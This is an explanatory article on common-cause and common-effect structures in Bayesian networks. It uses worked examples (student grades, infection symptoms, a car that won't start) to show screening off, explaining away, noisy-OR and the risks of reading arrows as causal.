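# Common-cause and common-effect structures in Bayesian networks and the risk of reading them as causal effects

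## What a Bayesian network says and how three variables can be joined

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows with a set of probability tables. A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether a patient smokes or a student's grade. The arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, and the tables give the form and strength of each dependence. Judea Pearl described the framework in the 1980s. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) lists later uses in areas including protein networks, cancer care, engineering faults and air pollution.

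Most people also use arrows to draw causes, so readers tend to take a Bayesian network for a causal diagram. That reading is sometimes right but often wrong, and the two kinds of diagram look exactly alike.

### The graph, the tables and independence

The arrows must form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that each has a direction and following them never leads back to the starting point. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. A's descendants are all the variables reachable from A by following arrows.

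Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. P(B | A) means the probability of B given A. In an example from Kitson and colleagues, cancer is the only parent of dyspnoea (shortness of breath), so the table for dyspnoea has two rows. The probability of dyspnoea is 0.9 for a patient with cancer and 0.05 for one without. The table for a variable with no parents has a single row.

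Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values of all the variables at once:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This product is the factorisation. Koller and Friedman's textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation* works through a network about a student. The student's Grade depends on Intelligence and on the Difficulty of the course. The score on the SAT, an American college admissions test, depends on Intelligence alone. A professor who remembers nobody's name writes a recommendation Letter by looking only at the Grade. The factorisation is therefore

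P(Intelligence) × P(Difficulty) × P(Grade | Intelligence, Difficulty) × P(SAT | Intelligence) × P(Letter | Grade)

The probability that a student is intelligent, takes an easy course, gets a B, has a high SAT score and receives a weak letter is the product of five table entries: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.0046. The tables need 15 separate numbers in total, while a plain list of the joint distribution would need 47, because the five variables have 48 possible combinations of values and the last probability follows from the fact that all 48 sum to one.

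The saving comes from independence. Two variables A and B are independent when learning one does not change the probability of the other. This is written A ⊥ B and means that P(B | A) = P(B), or equivalently P(A, B) = P(A) P(B). If A and B are independent and have probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, both occur with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Conditional independence is the same idea after one has learned something else. A and B are independent given C when, once C is known, learning A does not change the probability of B:

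P(B | A, C) = P(B | C), or A ⊥ B | C

In the cancer example, a smoker is more likely than a non-smoker to have a cloudy X-ray. But once a doctor knows that the patient has cancer, the smoking history does not change the probability of a cloudy X-ray. X-ray and smoking are therefore dependent, but independent given cancer.

Heckerman (1996) points out in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* that missing arrows encode independences. Each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Further independences follow by d-separation, a rule for reading them off the graph. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables encodes no independences, so it can fit any distribution.

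An arrow from A to B allows B to depend on A but doesn't guarantee that it does, because the rows of B's probability table may be identical. If B has probability 0.6 whatever the value of A, the network A → B is a valid description of two independent variables. Many authors rule this out by requiring that the graph have no unnecessary arrows, and from here on an arrow stands for a real dependence.

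### Chain, common cause and common effect

Three variables can form 25 directed acyclic graphs. Twelve of them have exactly two arrows and come in three shapes.

| Shape | Picture | Other name | In the student network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → C → B | | Intelligence → Grade → Letter |
| Common cause | A ← C → B | Fork | Grade ← Intelligence → SAT |
| Common effect | X → E ← Y | Collider | Difficulty → Grade ← Intelligence |

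Each graph determines how the joint distribution factorises. A chain gives P(A) P(C | A) P(B | C), a common cause gives P(C) P(A | C) P(B | C), and a common effect gives P(X) P(Y) P(E | X, Y). If every variable has two values, the table for E has four rows because E has two parents. The common effect then needs six numbers in all, while the chain and the common cause each need five.

A common effect is a v-structure when no arrow joins X and Y directly. Usage varies a little; Kitson and colleagues define the term this way and note that others say "unshielded collider". In larger networks, one variable can belong to several of these structures. In the three student examples, Grade is the common effect in one, the middle of the chain in another and an outer variable in the third.

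The names "common cause" and "common effect" are somewhat unfortunate because they describe the directions of the arrows, and people use them whether or not any variable in the diagram causes another.

### Two readings of an arrow

The graph can be read probabilistically, as encoding only a factorisation and the independences that go with it, or causally, in which case each parent is also a direct cause of its child. Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, use "belief network" for a graph that represents only independences and "causal network" for one that also represents each variable's parents as its causes. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, make explicit that "direct" is relative to the variables in the graph. Adding an intermediate step to the diagram can turn a direct cause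 into an indirect one.

The difference matters when someone wants to act. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of smoking. If smoking causes lung cancer, quitting lowers the risk. If instead a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, smokers would still get cancer more often, but quitting would not lower their risk. The correlation is enough to predict who will fall ill, but predicting the effect of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, takes causal knowledge.

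Two variables are enough to show that an arrow need not be causal. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B)

The network A → B factorises the joint distribution as P(A)P(B | A), and B → A factorises it as P(B)P(A | B). Every joint distribution of A and B fits both networks.

In the student example, suppose 30% of students are highly intelligent, and that a high SAT score has probability 0.8 for them and 0.05 for everyone else. These are the tables for Intelligence → SAT, and they imply that a student is both highly intelligent and high-scoring with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The equivalent tables for SAT → Intelligence say that 27.5% of students score high, and that 87.3% of high scorers are highly intelligent, against 8.3% of low scorers. The probability of being both is 0.275 × 0.873, which is again 0.24. The other three combinations of intelligence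 and score also have the same probabilities in both versions. Each version uses three numbers, and no collection of student records, however large, could favour one over the other.

If the arrows are read as causal, one network implies that intelligence affects test scores, and the other implies that test scores affect intelligence. Heckerman (2013), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, treats such hypotheses as mutually exclusive, except where the variables are related deterministically, like the pressure and volume of a gas in a closed system.

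Larger networks can contain arrows that make even less causal sense. Heckerman's tutorial builds a network for detecting credit-card fraud by taking the variables in some order and giving each one the parents it needs from among those before it. The order fraud, age, sex, petrol purchase, jewellery purchase produces four arrows. The reverse order produces all ten possible arrows, including one from a recent jewellery purchase to the cardholder's age. Both networks can represent the same distribution. Readers would not take that arrow as causal, but only because they already know that buying jewellery cannot change someone's age.

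Many networks do have causal arrows. Heckerman recommends drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, because people can easily name causes and the resulting graph almost always gives a correct factorisation. *The Bayesian Network Representation* gives similar advice and adds that causal graphs tend to need fewer arrows. However, *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) found no consensus among researchers on how to interpret the arrows.

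### Learning the arrows from data

An expert who draws a network by hand can be asked what the arrows were meant to express. In structure learning, an algorithm finds the graph from data, so there is no one to ask. There are two main families of methods. Constraint-based algorithms test for independence and conditional independence, remove the link between two variables when a test finds them independent, and then orient the remaining links where they can. Score-based algorithms score candidate graphs and look for one with a high score. They can't try every graph, because five variables already allow 29,281 and eight allow nearly 800 billion. A common shortcut is hill climbing, which usually starts with no arrows, makes whichever single addition, deletion or reversal raises the score most, and repeats this until no such change helps. The resulting graph may not be the one with the highest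 score.

A widely used score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = log-likelihood − ½ log N × F

The log-likelihood, which measures fit, is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the data when its table entries match the frequencies in the data. N is the number of cases, and F is the number of free parameters, the table entries that have to be specified. A variable with r values and q combinations of parent values has (r − 1) × q free parameters. Adding an arrow never worsens the fit, so without the second term the algorithm would tend to select ever denser graphs. The second term lowers the score by half the logarithm of N for each free parameter.

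Take 1,000 students whose records match the SAT example exactly, and use natural logarithms. Each parameter then costs about 3.45.

| Network | Log-likelihood | Free parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | −1,199.0 | 2 | −1,205.9 |
| Intelligence → SAT | −899.9 | 3 | −910.3 |
| SAT → Intelligence | −899.9 | 3 | −910.3 |

Scores closer to zero are better, so an arrow clearly belongs in the network. Its direction doesn't affect the score, because BIC gives equal scores to any two graphs that imply the same independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent.

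A hill-climbing program still has to draw the arrow one way or the other. Kitson and Constantinou (2025), in *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, traced how such a program learned Asia, a small standard network about patient diagnosis, from 10,000 cases. It first linked bronchitis and dyspnoea, and both directions improved the score equally. The program broke the tie by the order of the columns in the dataset, which was alphabetical, and happened to choose the correct direction. The second link was also a tie, and the same rule led it to choose the wrong direction. That mistake led to others, including an arrow between lung cancer and tuberculosis that the true network does not contain.

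### Two ways to misread the diagram

The first misreading is to read an arrow as a cause. *Causal Queries from Observational Data in Biological Systems via Bayesian Networks* (2018) observes that one is "often tempted" to see causal dependence in X → Y, although the graph by itself supports no interpretation beyond the independences. In a learned network, as Asia shows, the direction of an arrow may depend only on the order of the columns.

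The other misreading is to assume that any two variables connected in the diagram affect each other, even if no arrow joins them directly. In the student network, Grade and SAT score are connected through Intelligence, and a student with a high SAT score is more likely to have a high grade. This does not imply that coaching for the SAT would raise the grade, even if every arrow in the network represented a cause.

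## How a common cause makes its children dependent

Suppose that infection (C) is the parent of both cough (A) and fever (B), and that no arrow joins cough and fever. Half the patients at a clinic have the infection. An infected patient has a cough with probability 0.8 and a fever with probability 0.8. For an uninfected patient, both probabilities are 0.2.

### Deriving the pattern

The network factorises as P(A, B, C) = P(C) P(A | C) P(B | C). Dividing both sides by P(C) gives

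P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C)

so the children are independent given their parent, whatever numbers the tables contain. If nobody knows C, the probability of A and B together is an average over the values of C:

P(A, B) = P(C) P(A | C) P(B | C) + P(¬C) P(A | ¬C) P(B | ¬C)

where ¬C means that the infection is absent. An average of products does not usually equal the product of the averages. When C has two values, some algebra gives the exact gap:

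P(A, B) − P(A) P(B) = P(C) P(¬C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | ¬C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | ¬C)]

In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. It is zero only if C never varies or one of its children doesn't depend on it. It would be negative if infection made coughs more likely and fevers less likely.

A parent with three or more values can leave its children independent by coincidence. Suppose infection is equally likely to be absent, mild or severe, and the probability of a cough is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, while that of a fever is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. Both children depend on infection, but the positive and negative contributions to their covariance cancel exactly, so cough and fever are independent. Shalizi (2015), in *Graphical Causal Models*, describes faithfulness, the usual assumption against such cases, as ruling out "conspiracies among the parameters".

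The joint distribution for the original example is small enough to print.

| | Cough and fever | Cough only | Fever only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| No infection | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| All patients | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Among all patients, half have a cough, so the probability of fever given a cough is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68. Without a cough, it is 0.16 / 0.50 = 0.32. Among infected patients, the probability of fever is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8 with a cough and 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8 without one. Among uninfected patients, it is 0.2 with or without a cough.

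A cough is evidence of infection, and infection makes fever more likely. Hearing a cough raises the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of fever rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the doctor already knows that the patient is infected, the cough doesn't change the probability of fever. Infection then screens off cough from fever, though people often still treat the cough as evidence of fever in such cases.

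As Shalizi puts it, causal influence runs only along the arrows, but statistical information can flow in either direction. Here, information flows from cough to fever by going against the arrow from infection to cough and then along the arrow from infection to fever. The cough need not affect the fever for this to happen, and if the arrows are causal, suppressing the cough would not change the fever.

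Screening off can also hide a correlation. In *Retrieving the Baby*, Price (2026) imagines two rare diseases that both come from abnormalities on the Y chromosome. They are correlated in the general population, because only people with a Y chromosome get either. A clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome would find no correlation in its records, because its admissions policy holds the common cause fixed.

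### The chain has the same pattern

The chain A → C → B factorises as P(A) P(C | A) P(B | C). Since P(A) P(C | A) and P(C) P(A | C) both equal P(A, C), this is the same as the common-cause factorisation P(C) P(A | C) P(B | C). A and B are therefore also dependent in general in a chain, and independent given C.

The infection table can also describe a chain, with the same entries. A now stands for close contact with an infected person, which half the patients have had and which raises the probability of infection from 0.2 to 0.8. Infection leads to fever as before. The probability of fever is 0.68 for a patient who has had contact and 0.32 for one who hasn't. Once the doctor knows whether the patient is infected, knowing about the contact doesn't change the probability of fever.

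Preventing contact would prevent fevers in this chain, but preventing coughs would not prevent fevers in the common-cause structure. Because the two tables are identical, a doctor cannot tell from the numbers alone which situation applies.

### Reichenbach's principle

The derivation started from a graph and ended with a correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in the other direction in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. If two events occur together more often than independence would allow, and neither causes the other, then on his view they have an earlier common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists the four conditions that the common cause C has to meet:

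1. A and B are independent given C.
2. A and B are independent given ¬C.
3. A is more likely when C occurs than when it does not.
4. B is more likely when C occurs than when it does not.

Three events that meet these conditions, such as infection, cough and fever, form what Reichenbach called a conjunctive fork. Together the conditions imply that A and B are positively correlated, because they make both brackets in the formula for the gap positive.

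Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each actor is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%.

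When both people are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.877, so about one double illness in eight occurs when the food is not tainted. The common cause principle supports inferring a kind of common cause from a lasting correlation, but it does not establish that the cause was present on any particular night.

The encyclopedia's supplement, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, adds that C must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Something that is always present cannot produce a correlation. Atoms are never absent, so the supplement rejects the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that Jean Perrin's case for their existence is a common-cause argument.

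A variable can meet Reichenbach's four conditions for a conjunctive fork without being a common cause, because the middle variable of a chain can meet them too. Reichenbach also hoped to use conjunctive forks to define the direction of causation, and this overlap is one reason they were a poor choice.

Reichenbach's principle is a claim about the world and could be false, whereas screening off in a Bayesian network follows from the factorisation. The principle matters when the arrows are read causally, because that reading usually relies on a closely related assumption, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes. The condition implies a general version of Reichenbach's principle, in which several common causes may have to be known together to screen off their effects.

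### Objections to the principle

Some objections concern causes that act by chance. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. Given that the process is running, the two appear together with probability 0.8. If the process screened them off from each other, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. His reply is good if the principle is an empirical generalisation, which is all a data analyst needs, but poor if the principle is meant as a truth about the concept of causation.

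Salmon and Gerhard Schurz raised a similar problem about conserved quantities. If a 2 kg brick breaks in two by pure chance, one piece weighs 1.2 kg exactly when the other weighs 0.8 kg. An earlier event can screen off the two weights from each other only if it determines where the brick will break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical physics has no processes that combine chance with conservation in this way, though some interpretations of quantum mechanics do.

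Other correlations come from how the events are defined. If region A of a dartboard lies inside region B, a dart that hits A must also hit B, even without a common cause. Defenders of the common cause principle therefore restrict it to distinct events. They have not found a satisfactory definition of "distinct", because two regions may overlap almost completely without either containing the other.

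The best-known counterexample comes from Elliott Sober's *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001). Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so bread tends to be expensive in years with high water. Neither causes the other, and there is no reason to expect a common cause. The usual reply is that successive years are not independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the correlation in the records does not show that the underlying probabilities are correlated.

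Sober rejects the attempts to save the common cause principle from his example of Venetian sea levels and British bread prices, which both rise over time without a common cause. One attempt excludes series in which successive values depend on each other. That could also exclude Reichenbach's theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill on Monday is likely to be ill on Tuesday as well. Excluding such series is still sound advice for data analysis, since a structure-learning program that treats each year as an independent case may well link sea levels to bread prices.

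The hardest case comes from quantum mechanics, where measurements on two entangled particles can be correlated even when the particles are too far apart for any signal to pass between them without exceeding the speed of light. Bell's theorem rules out an ordinary common cause that would screen off the results from each other, given certain assumptions, including that the hidden cause does not also influence which measurements the experimenters choose.

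Some physicists and philosophers keep the principle by changing what may count as a common cause. According to *Noncommuting common causes revisited* (2024), the principle can be recovered in some quantum theories if the common cause need not commute with the correlated events, which roughly means that the order of measurement may matter. Price instead attributes the correlations to selection, which can make independent causes correlated and which the principle was never meant to cover. The dispute is still open, but it gives no reason to doubt the principle for coughs and fevers.

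The principle may also be too easy to satisfy. Mathematicians have proved that any correlation in a classical probability model can be given a common cause meeting Reichenbach's four conditions if hidden events can be added to the model. A correlation alone therefore can't refute the principle. But the proof doesn't show that the hidden event exists, so claiming a common cause that is missing from the data requires separate evidence.

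### Many children: the naive Bayes classifier

A common cause can have any number of children. In a naive Bayes classifier, one variable, the class, is the only parent of every other variable, and the others are called features. The class might be a disease and the features its symptoms, or the class might be the topic of a document and the features the words in it. The factorisation is

P(C, X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(C) × P(X₁ | C) × … × P(Xₙ | C)

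With 20 yes-or-no symptoms and one yes-or-no disease, the tables need 41 numbers, while an unrestricted joint distribution needs 2,097,151.

To classify a case, the program starts from the odds of one class against another and multiplies them by a ratio for each feature:

P(c₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) / P(c₂ | x₁, …, xₙ) = [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] × [P(x₁ | c₁) / P(x₁ | c₂)] × … × [P(xₙ | c₁) / P(xₙ | c₂)]

In the infection example, the starting odds are 1 to 1. A cough multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and so does a fever. A patient with both has odds of 16 to 1, so the probability of infection is 0.94, which matches 0.32 / 0.34 from the joint table.

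Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class, although people often describe it as assuming that they are independent overall. The classifier relies on each feature being informative about the class, and this makes cough and fever dependent across all patients.

Features are often dependent even within a class. *The Bayesian Network Representation* gives the example of heart disease, with high blood pressure and obesity as features. The two tend to occur together, so naive Bayes counts much of the same evidence twice. In an extreme case, a patient record has two "cough" columns that always agree. Naive Bayes then multiplies the odds of infection by 4 twice instead of once, which gives a probability of 0.94 instead of the correct 0.8. Some early diagnostic systems of this type did better than expert physicians, but in some studies their performance fell as they used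 more features.

The classifier is still used. *Federated Learning with Discriminative Naive Bayes Classifier* (2025) notes that its accuracy is frequently competitive even though its assumption is often violated, and *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) describes it as a good baseline for more complex classifiers. It can be accurate despite the violation partly because it only has to rank the right class first. In the record with the duplicated cough, for example, it gives the same diagnosis even though its probability is wrong.

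The designer points the arrows from the class to the features because that keeps the conditional probability tables small. In the heart disease model, an arrow runs from heart disease to obesity, although obesity is a risk factor for heart disease. A reader who interpreted that arrow as causal would get the direction of the effect wrong.

### When the measurement of the common cause is noisy

A doctor is rarely certain whether a patient is infected, and relies on a test. Suppose the test is correct for 90% of infected patients and 90% of uninfected patients, and its errors don't depend on whether the patient has a cough or fever. The test result is then a third child of infection.

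Among patients who test positive, the odds of infection are 9 to 1. A cough raises the odds to 36 to 1, and the absence of a cough lowers them to 2.25 to 1. The probability of infection is therefore 0.973 with a cough and 0.692 without. The probability of fever is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of infection, so it is 0.784 with a cough and 0.615 without. Looking only at patients who test positive therefore removes only about half of the original difference of 0.36.

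| Accuracy of the test | Fever, given positive test and cough | Fever, given positive test and no cough | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| 80% | 0.765 | 0.500 | 0.265 |
| 90% | 0.784 | 0.615 | 0.168 |
| 99% | 0.798 | 0.777 | 0.022 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |

This is consistent with the common-cause pattern. The graph implies that cough and fever are independent given infection, not given a test for infection. But a constraint-based learning algorithm that had the test result but not the infection status would still find cough and fever dependent, and with enough data it would leave a link between them.

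Recording the common cause too coarsely has a similar effect. Suppose that half the infections are severe, with probability 0.95 for each symptom, and half are mild, with probability 0.65, so the average is still 0.8. But among all infected patients, fever has probability 0.83 with a cough and 0.69 without one, because a cough suggests a severe infection. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) states more generally that merging the values of a common cause usually destroys screening off.

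Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise with temperature. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt. Temperature accounted for only 40% of the variation in these ratings, and controlling for them left a correlation of 0.33. The spurious correlation remained statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

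More data makes this worse, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the association that the noisy measurement leaves behind. When only the common cause has measurement error, a less reliable measurement always leaves more spurious association, as in the table above. Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false positives were most common when measurements were moderately reliable, which might suggest that a very bad measurement is safer than a mediocre one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced that result to the assumption that the suspected cause and the common cause are measured equally badly.

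A noisy measurement is usually still worth using. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) proves that, under two conditions, adjusting for an imperfect measurement of a common cause of a treatment and an outcome brings the estimated effect closer to the truth, or at least no further away. The common cause must push the treatment and the outcome each in a consistent direction, and the measurement must track the common cause without depending on the treatment or the outcome in any other way. The result covers ages grouped into ranges and the 2020 census figures, to which the US Census Bureau added random noise to protect privacy.

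Adjusting for a noisy measurement of a common cause can leave a correlation between its effects, and it is hard to tell how much of that correlation is due to the noise. Sajadi (2026), in *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error*, gives an example with three normally distributed variables, each with variance 1. Two of them have a correlation of 0.18, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the third, a noisy measurement of their common cause. If noise makes up half the variance of the measurement, the common cause accounts for the whole correlation, since 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.18. If noise makes up a quarter, the common cause accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.12, leaving 0.06 unexplained.

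The observed data are the same in both cases, so a larger sample would not help. The analyst needs outside information about the noise, for example from measuring the same people twice. Sajadi's method starts from a limit on how noisy the measurement could be and calculates the largest association that this much noise could leave behind. It counts only a larger association as evidence of a further connection.

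## How a common effect keeps its causes independent until it is observed

The parents of a common effect are independent until the effect is known, and then they usually become dependent. Knowing a common cause, by contrast, makes its children independent.

Suppose a car may fail to start (E) because of a flat battery (X) or an empty tank (Y), and neither fault makes the other more likely. The network is X → E ← Y. A driver who learns only that the tank is full has learned nothing about the battery. But if the driver already knows that the car won't start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely.

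### Deriving the pattern

The network factorises as P(X, Y, E) = P(X) P(Y) P(E | X, Y). If nobody has tried to start the car, the probability of X and Y together is a sum over both outcomes:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y) × [P(E | X, Y) + P(¬E | X, Y)] = P(X) P(Y)

The bracket equals one because the car either fails to start or starts. The causes are therefore independent, whatever numbers the table for E contains. Once the car has failed to start, the probability becomes

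P(X, Y | E) = P(X) P(Y) P(E | X, Y) / P(E)

X and Y are still independent only if P(E | X, Y) is the product of a number that depends on X alone and a number that depends on Y alone. When both causes have two values, this amounts to

P(E | X, Y) × P(E | ¬X, ¬Y) = P(E | X, ¬Y) × P(E | ¬X, Y)

This equality can hold for one outcome of E. Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions, a Property of "Noisy-Or" Models*, shows that if it holds for both outcomes, E does not depend on one of its parents. So if all three variables are binary and E depends on both causes, observing E must make the causes dependent for at least one outcome.

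When an effect has more than two values, its causes can remain independent even after it is observed. Suppose a dashboard has one warning light for a battery fault and another for a fuel fault, each slightly unreliable, and a modeller treats the pair of lights as one variable with four values. Both faults are parents of this variable, but they remain independent given its value because each light carries information about only one of them.

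Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proves that such exceptions, where an independence holds that the graph does not imply, have probability zero if the probability tables are drawn at random from any smooth distribution. But the tables for a designed system such as a dashboard are not random, and *The Bayesian Network Representation* warns that tables with a special structure can produce extra independences that are not accidental.

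### The noisy-OR rule

The table for E needs a probability for every combination of faults. The noisy-OR rule fills in the table using one number per cause, its strength, which is the probability that the cause produces the effect when nothing else does. Each cause that is present succeeds or fails independently of the others. A background rate, or leak, covers everything outside the network, such as a broken starter motor. The effect is absent only if the background and all the causes present fail to produce it:

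P(¬E | causes) = (1 − background rate) × (1 − strength of first cause present) × (1 − strength of second cause present) × …

If every strength is 1 and the background rate is 0, this is the ordinary logical "or". The car example uses 0.8 for both strengths and 0.1 for the background rate.

| Faults present | Calculation | Probability that the car does not start |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.9 | 0.1 |
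| Flat battery only | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Empty tank only | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.964 |

A flat battery alone gives 0.82 rather than 0.8 because something in the background may stop the car even when the battery doesn't.

With ten yes-or-no causes, the full table has 1,024 rows, while noisy-OR needs only 11 numbers. This reduction relies on the assumption, stated in *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013), that the impact of one cause does not depend on which others have already been applied. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) calls noisy-OR the most widely used rule for common effects, but notes recent criticism that it may be unrealistic because causes can strengthen or weaken each other.

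### The car that does not start

Let each fault have probability 0.2. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution.

| | Does not start | Starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 0.0386 | 0.0014 | 0.04 |
| Flat battery only | 0.1312 | 0.0288 | 0.16 |
| Empty tank only | 0.1312 | 0.0288 | 0.16 |
| Neither fault | 0.0640 | 0.5760 | 0.64 |
| All cars | 0.3650 | 0.6350 | 1.00 |

If the car does not start, the probability of a flat battery rises from 0.2 to (0.0386 + 0.1312) / 0.3650, or about 0.47. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, the probability falls to 0.0386 / (0.0386 + 0.1312), or about 0.23. If the driver instead finds that the tank is full, the probability rises to 0.1312 / (0.1312 + 0.0640), or about 0.67.

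The fall from 0.47 to 0.23 is an example of explaining away. The empty tank accounts for the failure, so there is less reason to suspect the battery. People usually adjust their estimates in the same direction, but often by too little.

Even after the tank is found empty, the probability of a flat battery is still slightly above its original 0.2, because a car with both faults is a little less likely to start than one with only an empty tank. If an empty tank always kept the car from starting, the probability would return to exactly 0.2, since the failure to start would then carry no information about the battery. *The Bayesian Network Representation* gives a medical example in which a patient with a fever and a sore throat fears mononucleosis and is relieved to hear that it is flu, although it is possible to have both.

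Working in odds shows where the numbers come from. Before anything is observed, the odds of a flat battery are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The failure to start multiplies these odds by 0.82 / 0.1 = 8.2 when the tank is full, but by only 0.964 / 0.82, or 1.18, when it is empty. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the general condition that explaining away occurs when one cause raises the probability of the effect by a smaller ratio if the other cause is present.

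When a car won't start, finding a full tank raises the probability of a flat battery, but filling the tank would not drain the battery. A garage that sees only cars that won't start would find empty tanks and flat batteries negatively correlated in its records, even though neither fault affects the other.

If the car does start, the probability of a flat battery falls to 0.048 whether the tank is empty (0.00144 / 0.03024) or full (0.0288 / 0.6048), so the two faults are independent given that the car started. Under the noisy-OR rule, the probability of starting is a product with a separate factor for each fault, which is what independence requires. Agosta shows that this holds for every noisy-OR table. In his example, paw prints in a house could come from a Persian or a tabby. If a visitor finds prints, evidence for one cat counts against the other, but if there are no prints, both cats become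 less likely and remain independent.

### When the evidence is indirect

Often people observe only something further down the network, not the effect itself. Suppose a colleague doesn't know whether the car started but can see whether its driver is late for work. The driver is late with probability 0.9 if the car does not start and 0.2 if it does. Lateness is a child of E, so observing it also makes the two faults dependent. This table gives the probability of a flat battery.

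| What else is known | Tank not checked | Tank empty | Tank full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The car did not start | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| The car started | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The driver is late | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| The driver is on time | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

If the driver is late, an empty tank makes a flat battery less likely, as it does when the car is known not to have started, but the effect is weaker. If the driver is on time, an empty tank makes a flat battery more likely. The driver's punctuality suggests that the car started, which lowers the probability of both faults. Learning that the tank is empty makes it less certain that the car started, so the probability of a flat battery rises part of the way back.

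Druzdzel and Henrion (2013) prove in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* that in every noisy-OR table, if there is indirect evidence for the effect, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely. If the indirect evidence is against the effect, learning this makes the other cause more likely, unless the evidence rules the effect out completely.

### When one cause makes the other more likely

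Explaining away is only one form that dependence given a common effect can take. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, give the exact condition for two independent yes-or-no causes. Once the effect has occurred, one cause lowers the probability of the other if

P(E | X, Y) × P(E | ¬X, ¬Y) < P(E | X, ¬Y) × P(E | ¬X, Y)

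For the car, the left side is 0.964 × 0.1 = 0.096 and the right side is 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.672. If the left side is larger, each cause raises the probability of the other. In *Explaining 'explaining away'*, Wellman and Henrion (1993) call the property that determines which case applies "product synergy".

The left side tends to be larger when both causes are needed. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is a fire, which requires both flammable material and a source of ignition. Suppose each is present with probability 0.2, and smoke appears with probability 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. Seeing smoke raises the probability of flammable material from 0.2 to 0.39. Finding a source of ignition raises it further, to 0.69, and ruling one out returns it to 0.2. If smoke had no other source, smoke alone would establish both causes, so finding one would not change the probability of the other.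 In an example from *The Bayesian Network Representation*, someone may have been murdered, and learning that a suspect had a motive makes it more likely that the suspect also had the opportunity.

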